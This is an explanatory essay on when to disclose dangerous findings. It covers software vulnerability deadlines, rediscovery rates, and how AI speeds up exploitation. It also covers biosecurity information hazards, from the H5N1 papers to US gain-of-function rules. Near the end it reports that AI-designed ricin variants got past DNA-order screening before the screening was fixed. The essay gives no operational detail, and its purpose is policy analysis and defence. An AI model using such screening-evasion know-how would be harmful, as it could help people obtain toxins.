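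The deadline need not be 90 days. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, notes that CERT/CC, which mediates between researchers and software makers, gave makers 45 days. Ozment also reviews economic models of disclosure timing. In one, makers are too slow without a deadline, and neither immediate publication nor permanent silence is best. In another, the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to repair, how dangerous it is and who uses the software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timing open by default, partly because harder flaws may need longer collaboration.

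Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports usually cover only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone able to do the remaining work could probably have attacked without the report. This argument was reasonable while the remaining work took a lot of effort, but it gets weaker as AI models do more of that work.

In 2020, Project Zero published the details on day 90 even if the maker had released its fix the day before. Makers worried that most users would not have installed the fix by then. Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero would instead wait 30 days after any fix that met the deadline. Under this "90+30" rule, if a maker released a fix on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

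Willis acknowledged that the extra month also had a drawback for defenders, who would find it harder to assess the risk, test the fix and detect attacks without the details. Attackers depended less on publication, because they had good reason to study the patch and work out what it repaired. According to Project Zero, defenders don't usually have the resources for that much analysis. So once a patch is out, withholding the details can hinder defenders more than attackers.

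### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

If attackers already have a flaw, each day's delay in disclosing it leaves people exposed. But reporting a flaw that nobody else would ever have found may create a new danger, because attackers can learn from the patch where to look.

In 2004 Rescorla argued that the second possibility was the usual one. He treated discovery as a random draw from a pool of flaws, so if the pool is very large, two people will rarely find the same one. His figures for four operating systems showed no clear sign that the pool was shrinking. In a broader set of 1,391 flaws, even the more optimistic of two models implied that half of any year's flaws would still be undiscovered about two and a half years later. If pools are this large, the later stage of offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which defenders benefit, could be a long way off.

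Ozment replied in 2005 that Rescorla's data were too poor to settle the matter. Better data on the OpenBSD operating system suggested that its pool of flaws was shrinking, although a later analysis found that the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had first thought. Ozment also found that different people often discovered the same flaws in Microsoft products within a fairly short time of each other. This is plausible if researchers use similar methods and look in similar places, so that the flaws they find are not a random sample.

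The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained rare data on flaws that people were keeping secret. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, published in 2017, studied more than 200 zero-days and the attack programs written for them. CyberScoop gives the proportion that other people had discovered after each interval:

- 0.87 percent after 90 days
- 5.7 percent after a year
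- 40 percent after 14 years.

On average, a zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public, but about a quarter of the attack programs stopped working within 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. According to The Intercept (2017), severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes two limitations of these rates. The sample was small and may have been unusual, and the rates measure how often flaws became public, not how often hostile agencies found them in secret. The rate for attackers could be higher, because spies keep quiet about the flaws they find, or lower, because some of the public discoveries came from honest researchers.

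In another 2017 study, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached much higher figures. They examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were discovered at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 20 percent within 90 days. They counted duplicate discoveries in public records, so their estimate mostly covers flaws that researchers found in popular products and reported, while RAND's covers flaws that a group kept for its own use. Neither study directly measures how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

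AI has probably made it more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Soon afterwards, another researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. These cases don't show how often rediscovery happens. Anthropic, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, also reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure.

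### What a rediscovery rate implies

Rescorla reduces the decision to report a flaw to a formula. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise discover it. Let S be the damage from attacks while only that attacker and a few associates know about it, and P the damage from attacks after publication. Reporting the flaw leads to damage of P. Keeping quiet leads to damage of S + P if an attacker finds it, and none otherwise. Reporting is therefore better if

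p × (S + P) > P

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a flaw prevents $2 million of damage from secret attacks if attackers would have rediscovered it, but leads to $8 million of damage from public attacks if they would not have. Disclosure then reduces the expected damage only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80 percent. If automatic updates cut the damage from public attacks to $500,000, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Fast installation of updates can therefore justify disclosure even when rediscovery is fairly unlikely.

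The measured rates make the condition hard to meet. If p is 5.7 percent, RAND's figure for one year, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones to meet it. The threshold falls to 4 times at 20 percent and 1.5 times at 40 percent. The value of p should cover the whole period in which people use the software, so the one-year rate is too low for a program that will run for a decade.

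RAND's other main finding, that zero-days can last for years, favours disclosure. Rescorla cites an estimate that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. If they last much longer, S may be much larger than that estimate suggests, at least where attackers use the flaw often. Rescorla also left the effect of disclosure on makers out of the formula, because there was no good evidence that embarrassment led to better software. Later research that Ozment describes found that immediate publication made makers release patches faster and made them more likely to release one at all, though it also increased attacks. Project Zero's record suggests that giving makers a deadline before publication can get much of this benefit with less harm.

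The rediscovery rate also affects how long a maker can safely take to fix a flaw. If rediscovery is rare, there is less reason to report a flaw, but a maker who receives a report can fix it without much hurry. During a 90-day wait, fewer than 1 flaw in 100 would be rediscovered at RAND's rate, compared with 1 in 5 at the Android rate. The higher rate makes both reporting and repair urgent.

This reasoning led Project Zero to change its rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that AI has made rediscovery more likely and that attackers can now learn almost at once which flaw a patch fixes, so the extra 30 days protected few people and gave a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Makers had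 warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline.

The new rule gives software makers a reason to release fixes early. A fix released on day 47 gives users 43 days to install it before the details come out on day 90, while one released on day 83 gives them only 7. But Project Zero had the same rule in 2020, and Willis reported no significant change in how soon makers released fixes. Any speedup will probably have to come from the shorter deadlines and from AI tools that help write patches.

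Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadlines to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports from January 2027. But it will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The two policies seem to reflect different views of attackers. The wait does little against someone who can analyse a patch in an hour, but it may still hold back those who need the details explained. Silvanovich accepts that it is an imperfect model to assume every attacker acts instantly.

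Shorter deadlines also put more pressure on the people who write the fixes. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, warned that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The number of flaws discovered in 2026 has already passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports an even larger count from partners with early access to one company's models.

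### Defenders who can't update, or don't

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, so victims who could install it had time to do so.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Even flaws that attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a report by the rating agency Moody's described in Poireault (2026), *Exploited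 Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

Such neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and most had better targets than a medium-sized firm with little worth stealing. AI makes the gamble worse by reducing the labour an attack requires. It may also make attackers harder to trace, because investigators often identify them by habits such as reusing the same tools or working at particular hours.

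Some users cannot install a fix even if they want to. When a company that makes phone chips repairs a flaw, the phone's manufacturer has to build the repair into its own update before the owner can install it. Willis (2025) found that this delay considerably lengthens the life of a flaw. Project Zero occasionally makes exceptions for hardware, and allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Anthropic plans to agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

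Extra time helps only if the software's maker will eventually release an update. If the maker of a hospital scanner no longer issues updates, attackers can use a published flaw for as long as the scanner is in service. The hospital's best protection may be to disconnect the scanner from the internet, which the hospital is more likely to do if it knows about the flaw.

### Skill and organisation

Equifax had a patch, a government warning and a security department, but it lacked a reliable record of its own software. An internal audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how the company handled patches, and had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of equipment. The company had not carried out these recommendations when it was attacked.

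Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, argued in 2017 that failures of this kind matter more than technology does. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* defines the balance between two particular opponents by comparing the value each expects from its operations with their cost. That cost depends mainly on how skilfully an organisation creates and manages complicated technology. Slayton argues that attackers have done well mostly because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers often have simpler goals, and therefore rejects sweeping claims that cyberspace favours attack.

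Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. She estimates that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. Causing precise physical damage from a distance is hard and requires much more than a few unknown software flaws. Yet both sides probably valued the outcome at about a hundred times what they spent, so cost may not have influenced their decisions much.

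Stuxnet is a poor guide to ordinary crime, because a gang seeking a ransom doesn't need such precision. But Slayton's general point fits the Equifax case well. It also implies that publishing a flaw will help a well-run organisation and may harm a badly run one, even if both use the same software. AI could complicate her argument if it lets people buy skill they once had to develop. Attackers might benefit sooner, because defenders would still have to reorganise their work to use that skill.

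### How AI changes the balance

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) systematically examined whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 broader claims about its character, then considered how AI might change each. Lohn lists 44 expected effects but gives no overall verdict, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. Lohn describes the individual assessments as preliminary.

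CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University where Lohn works, gives several examples in its summary:

- AI will make digital systems larger and more complex, so there will be more to defend.
- It could do security work that currently overwhelms defenders.
- It could replace people at points where they are a known weakness, but AI components are often vulnerable too.
- If organisations remove manual controls, they may find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

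Lohn thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders can delay and obstruct them. That advantage depends on AI working reliably and on defenders keeping up with the faster discovery of flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation gives some indication of whether they are keeping up.

Three recent sources measure this time using different data. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses attacks detected by its own network. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) uses a US government catalogue of exploited flaws.

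| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Time from disclosure to exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid7, in Help Net Security | 43 serious flaws, July to September 2026 | Average of 3 days; 71 percent within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36 percent within a day; 63 percent within a week |
| Heaton | 1,656 in the government catalogue | Median of 272 days; 47 percent over a year |

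The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Heaton's dates depend on when the government confirmed an attack and listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The catalogue also began only in late 2021, so any older flaw in it appears to have gone years without being attacked. The shorter figures may be too low, because they don't yet include recent flaws that attackers will first use later. For new flaws that attackers want, a few days seems the better estimate of the time to first attack, but old flaws remain dangerous wherever people have not fixed them.

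A few days is much less than the 87 days in the Moody's report, so Lohn's condition about keeping up does not currently hold for trailing-edge organisations. Discovery has also sped up. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google research which found that monthly disclosures roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in that period, up from about 11 a month in 2025. Zero-days accounted for some of the increase, but the researchers think most of it came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI helps attackers learn from patches and announcements.

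In one case, an AI agent working for defenders discovered a flaw in remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and six groups were within a week. Disclosure probably still helped customers who updated in the first three days, but it clearly helped attackers target the rest.

In the same research, attackers were seen using only about 1 in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Rapid7 found that AI had played an operational part in the attacks described in 8 percent of the reports it tracked from July to September, and concluded that exploitation had not yet risen as much as discovery. Three months is a short period, and the Google figures already show exploitation rising. But while attackers use so few flaws, an organisation that cannot patch everything within days can still protect itself fairly well by patching the right ones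 first. To identify those, staff need more than severity scores. They also need to know which flaws attackers are using and which of their own machines are reachable from the internet. Equifax, for example, had no reliable list of its machines.

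## Why is information about dangerous pathogens treated differently?

Protecting a population from a pathogen takes longer than patching software. Someone has to develop a vaccine, test it, make enough doses and get them to people who may not want them, and the pathogen keeps spreading in the meantime. This delay is the main reason for treating some findings about viruses more cautiously than software flaws. Some scientists want to keep such findings secret, and others would prefer that the research not be done at all.

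### When a vaccine in 100 days is too late

Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus, according to *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), by a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Testing, manufacturing and distribution take much longer. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine 100 days after scientists sequence a pandemic virus. But 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe.

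Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every five days. If nothing slows it down, the total passes 100,000 after 50 days and 100 million after 100. Publishing more about the virus would do little to help countermeasures catch up, because designing them is already the quickest step. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the difficulty of distributing the solution would cancel much of what defenders gain from the knowledge.

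*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives similar reasons for thinking that attackers have the advantage in biology, and adds that many viruses still have no cure. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence, but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Bengio and colleagues say that offence currently has the advantage. They cite RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), in which Casey Aveggio and three colleagues try to identify the broad asymmetries between offence and defence.

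Even with a judgement about biology as a whole, researchers still have to decide what to do with each finding. Esvelt is best known for inventing a kind of gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild species and might help eradicate malaria. He told nobody about the idea until he was confident that it favoured defence. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by another. His group reported its first experiment only because the overwriting had worked.

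Esvelt suggests three responses to a discovery that could spread by itself:

- If existing technology can easily counter it, the discoverer can publish.
- If a defence is feasible but not ready, the discoverer should keep quiet and help develop the defence first, much as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws.
- If no defence is in sight, the discoverer should say nothing and look for a safer way to achieve the same scientific goal, so that others have less reason to repeat the work.

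The last of these has no equivalent in Project Zero's rules, which always end in publication.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another. Both groups wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin sent its paper to Nature.

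In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. It wanted those details shared privately with scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them. Fouchier had already described the result at a conference, so it was too late to contain what Bostrom calls the idea hazard, and the board could only try to contain the data hazard.

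Selective sharing turned out to be difficult. Officials had no ready system for deciding which scientists around the world should see the missing details, and export-control law complicated sending them abroad. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board changed its advice at the end of March, after reading revised versions of the papers and hearing from the researchers. It now thought the details would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that they could help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild strains. The revised papers also made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early accounts had suggested. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science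 published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of work. The pause lasted about a year, and the US government released new rules the month after it ended, as Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

No one is known to have misused either paper. This is only weak evidence that the board's second decision was right, since 14 years could easily pass without a rare disaster even if the risk of one were serious. The board also faced an unattractive choice because, without a working system for private sharing, keeping the details from attackers meant keeping them from most defenders too.

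That choice came late in the process. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the H5N1 dispute as one of three cases to argue that existing security measures in biology are poorly suited to hazardous information. The main security concern used to be biological materials, which can be locked up, but is increasingly information. Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate hazards before the work begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

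Two other cases show why this is hard. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus much more lethal. A review before the experiment might well have missed this risk. In 2013 American researchers reported what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin would work against it. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had protected people from a smaller danger than the researchers feared, and had made it harder for outsiders to discover that the danger was smaller.

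### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt's plan is to restrict dangerous information until better defences make the restriction unnecessary. It starts from a division of possible attackers into four types:

| Type | Esvelt's 2022 estimate of how many are interested | What they want | Can others deter them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge, often for public health | Yes |
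| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | A deterrent | Yes |
| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Power to coerce others | Somewhat |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No |

A pandemic virus has little military use for a state because it spreads slowly by military standards and would also infect the state's own people. Zealots, however, would want to use one. The threat of retaliation does not deter them, and a vaccine would probably arrive too late, so Esvelt concludes that the best immediate protection is to keep them from learning which viruses could cause a pandemic.

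He thinks this is feasible because most zealots can't do original research. They depend on reputable scientists to identify a suitable virus and publish the evidence. A hostile state could claim to have found one, but such evidence is easy to fake, so few people would believe it until someone independent had checked it. An agreement could therefore achieve much of its purpose by binding only well-meaning scientists, who have more reason to comply than anyone else.

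Esvelt proposes a treaty, modelled on the ban on nuclear tests, to prohibit the small group of experiments that could show that a virus can cause a pandemic. Institutions would also be liable if their research made possible a catastrophe above some threshold, perhaps ten million deaths, even if someone else misused the research. They would have to buy insurance, which would put a price on a risk that Esvelt thinks most funders ignore. Security experts from outside the funding agency would review its calls for proposals, and leading journals would agree not to publish any paper that one of them had rejected as too dangerous.

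Esvelt would also restrict materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of hazards, though this was voluntary in 2022. He estimates that universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. A scientist who discovered a new danger could report it privately to the people who run the screening system, who would add it to the list along with plausible decoys. Companies could then block orders for it without knowing which entries were real. This avoids the usual problem that a warning to defenders also reaches attackers.

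The second part of the plan is detection. Monitoring stations would sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and flag any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. This method doesn't require a list of known pathogens, so an attacker could not avoid detection by choosing an unfamiliar one. Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. In the invented outbreak above, finding the virus 20 days earlier would mean finding it four doublings sooner, when one-sixteenth as many people were infected.

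The last step Esvelt proposes is defence. He wants governments to stockpile comfortable, reliable respirators for the people who provide food, water, power, policing and healthcare, perhaps a tenth of the population. Better ventilation and germ-killing lights would reduce transmission indoors without anyone changing their behaviour. The lights use wavelengths that don't seem to penetrate living skin or eyes, but Esvelt acknowledged that few studies had examined their safety and that nobody had tested how much they reduce transmission between people.

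In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) explain why a country would need both respirators and sequencing. In a very lethal outbreak, essential workers could be too frightened to go to work, and respirators might prevent this. A virus that caused few symptoms for years could infect most people before anyone noticed, so sequencing would have to detect it. They expect rapid vaccines and today's N95 masks to fail in these worst cases.

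Air filters and respirators work against viruses that nobody has identified, so defenders can build them while the most dangerous findings stay secret. This is a strong point in favour of the plan, although vaccine designers need more specific information. The plan's weakness is that it has no end date. If governments don't buy the respirators and employers don't install the lights, a restriction meant to be temporary could become permanent, and countries too poor to afford either would need it longest.

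### How many people could misuse a finding?

In 2022 Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to follow the simplest published methods for making a virus. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years, and at least three times as many scientists in related fields also worked with viruses. That gives about 10,000 people, and because the United States trains roughly a third of such scientists, the worldwide total is about 30,000. In the paper's summary, Esvelt more cautiously put the number of people who could make a pandemic virus, once it was identified, at more than 1,000. He also forecast that within a decade tens of thousands could cause a pandemic by themselves, if current trends continued.

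The usual objection is that a doctorate and a set of instructions are not enough. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and watching others, and that written methods often leave out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known deaths, although it did kill people with a chemical weapon.

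Esvelt uses Endo to make the opposite point, that some people have both the training and the will to commit mass murder. He answers the objection about skill by arguing that detailed protocols are written to remove the need for tacit knowledge, and that they seem to be working. In one study he cites, advances made in leading laboratories typically took one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students.

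Those figures describe single techniques, but an attacker would have to succeed at a series of tasks. If a project had five steps and a typical scientist had an even chance of completing each without help, only about 3 percent of scientists would complete all five, or fewer than 1,000 out of 30,000. Repeated attempts would raise that number, so the need for practical skill seems to reduce the danger a great deal without removing it.

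Few people able to cause a pandemic would want to. If one person in a million were willing, the low end of Bostrom's guess, there would be about a 3 percent chance that a group of 30,000 scientists included anyone willing. If 30 million people had the ability, about 30 of them would be willing. However, skill and intent may not be independent, since someone set on mass murder could train as a biologist. The estimate therefore depends most on how many skilled people are willing and how easily willing people can gain the skills, neither of which has been measured well.

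AI may be changing the second of these. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Practical work still seemed to be an obstacle then. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those who could use AI models completed the core series, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the models in the trial are now well out of date.

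A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, concluded that anyone hoping to develop a biological weapon with AI still faced many obstacles. One expert quoted in the article expected the situation to become much riskier within a year unless somebody intervened. Four years on, Esvelt seems to have been right that more people would gain access to the relevant skills, but his figure of 30,000 is a rough count of people with suitable training, not of people who could succeed. The absence of a known attack since 2022 does not test his forecast, because he expected the danger to jump only once someone had credibly identified a pandemic virus.

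### Searching for the next pandemic virus

From 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded PREDICT, a programme that sampled wild animals to look for new viruses. Researchers connected with PREDICT later published a ranking of viruses by their risk of spreading from animals to people. In October 2021 USAID announced a successor, DEEP VZN, with a budget of $125 million over five years. Its supporters hoped that knowing which viruses were circulating would help countries prevent outbreaks or prepare for them.

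Esvelt, criticising an unnamed agency's plans, called the security implications of publishing a list of viruses that could cause pandemics "ghastly". He argues that identifying these viruses would kill about a hundred people for every one it saved. He assumes that animals carry over a hundred times as many such viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a century, so any one virus has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. If publishing its identity creates a 1 percent chance of deliberate release each year, about one release can be expected over a century. Even if the warning always prevented the natural pandemic, expected releases would outnumber prevented pandemics by roughly a hundred to one.

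Esvelt calls the 1 percent figure conservative, but it is a judgement based on a few historical mass murderers. The conclusion depends heavily on this figure. If the other assumptions stayed the same, the expected harms and benefits would be equal at an annual chance of release of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought the need for practical skill made misuse a hundred times less likely than Esvelt does would see no clear case either way. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the research causes an accident, and some benefits of identifying a virus, such as vaccines that protect against its relatives.

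USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, years early, amid safety concerns that the BMJ reported. PREDICT had already ended, and the US government closed USAID in 2025. Ending these programmes removed one large source of the information Esvelt feared, though other countries and private funders can still pay for similar work.

Esvelt would spend the money on places where viruses often pass from animals to people. Local laboratories would identify the cause of an outbreak within one day, and would have 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of an experimental vaccine within ten days. This approach responds only to viruses that have infected people, so it doesn't require a list of viruses that might. But it would miss any outbreak that spread before anyone noticed it, and no country has yet produced a vaccine that fast.

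### What defenders need to know

Scientists object that restrictions can also keep information from the people trying to prevent pandemics. Health agencies watch flu strains in birds and other animals, and need to know which genetic changes are worrying. This need was one of the advisory board's reasons for supporting publication of the H5N1 papers. Vaccine designers need genetic sequences. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, and companies began designing vaccines within days, before they had samples.

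Openness was clearly right in that case because the virus was already spreading among people, so attackers gained very little from its genome, and defenders could not start without it. The benefits and risks are much more evenly balanced for a virus known only in animals, because an attacker may learn of a new option while defenders learn of a threat that will probably never arrive. Esvelt proposes that scientists leave out of public databases the parts of a new virus's genome that are needed to make the virus but not to research vaccines. He also says that his proposed ban on experiments would not slow vaccine or drug development.

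Many microbiologists disagree about how cleanly dangerous research can be separated from useful research. An experiment that shows how a virus might evade immunity can also show which vaccines need improvement. Restricting public data could also slow science, so some biosecurity researchers prefer graded access for legitimate scientists, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes. The advisory board wanted roughly this in 2011 but could not get it in time.

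### From reviewing papers to banning research

US policy has gradually moved towards stopping dangerous research before it starts. The government introduced rules for dual-use research in 2012, the year of the H5N1 decision, and added to them in 2014 and 2017. In 2024 it announced a policy that would have required special reviews of more studies, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

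In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement. Experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health worried that the order's broad wording could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for new rules passed without a policy. By then, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had told researchers to suspend some work.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that aims to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, or that has a substantial risk of doing so. It applies only if the consequences for society could be serious, and those consequences can include an information hazard. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government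 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

Work that might produce one of these outcomes, but doesn't meet the full definition, can still get funding. The researcher and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits, and an independent body must then make a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If an approved project turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule is sensible because no review of proposals can reliably predict surprises like the mouse virus. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

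The policy covers publication in much less detail. It suggests that journals consider extra review for papers on potentially dangerous research, and tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. Editors therefore still decide whether to publish most papers on such research, as they did in 2011, but they should receive fewer of them. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, says in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

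The ban seems to cover less of what worried Esvelt. Finding a dangerous virus in a bat and reporting it does not alter the virus, so the ban would not obviously apply. Federally funded work abroad may still need a separate risk assessment, and it cannot take place in countries the government lists as a concern. The ban also leaves out purely computational research, unless it involves those countries or other listed entities. Research without federal funding is exempt too, but institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind each year.

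Scientists' reactions have been mixed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that one of the society's officers argued for investing in safer laboratories and better training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among biosafety experts.

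Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter rules, said the policy's implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The earlier rules relied more on lists, which made it easier for laboratories to tell whether the rules applied, but also easier to miss a danger that nobody had listed. Researchers now have to judge for themselves whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A cautious university might abandon useful vaccine research to avoid losing five years of funding, while a careless one might decide that hardly anything qualifies. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to write guidance for institutions, and have until mid-January 2027 to add the new conditions to every grant.

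## Can dangerous biological data be shared with defenders only?

In 2011, a US advisory board tried to restrict the methods of the H5N1 bird flu experiments to vetted scientists, but it had no working system for deciding who should see them. Researchers have since looked for other options between full publication and secrecy. One team required people to apply for access to the sensitive parts of a study. Some AI developers have left hazardous data out of their models' training data, and a group of scientists and lawyers has proposed access rules for new data about viruses.

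### A flaw in the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for hazards, a practice Esvelt wanted to make universal. Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) pointed out in a Microsoft podcast that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which is why screening is a useful checkpoint.

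In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, tested whether screening software could detect dangerous proteins designed with AI. Working only on computers, they used freely available tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which failed to catch them.

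Horvitz and Wittmann treated the gap as a zero-day. They showed their paper to a few trusted people, including a US official who told them they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then recruited people who could fix the problem. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the group was willing to tell anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people were already close to the problem. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, said of them that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This reasoning applies Shevlane and Dafoe's point about counterfactual possession to the choice of whom to tell.

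The first fix took a week or two. The group then tested whether it worked for anything besides ricin, using about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). By about July 2024 the group was confident enough to tell DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the updates, through their industry consortium. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

At first, the four screening tools varied a lot, and some flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The makers of three of the tools then updated them. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the research, reports that the updates greatly improved detection of the variants more likely to behave like the original protein. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that about 3 percent of variants still got through.

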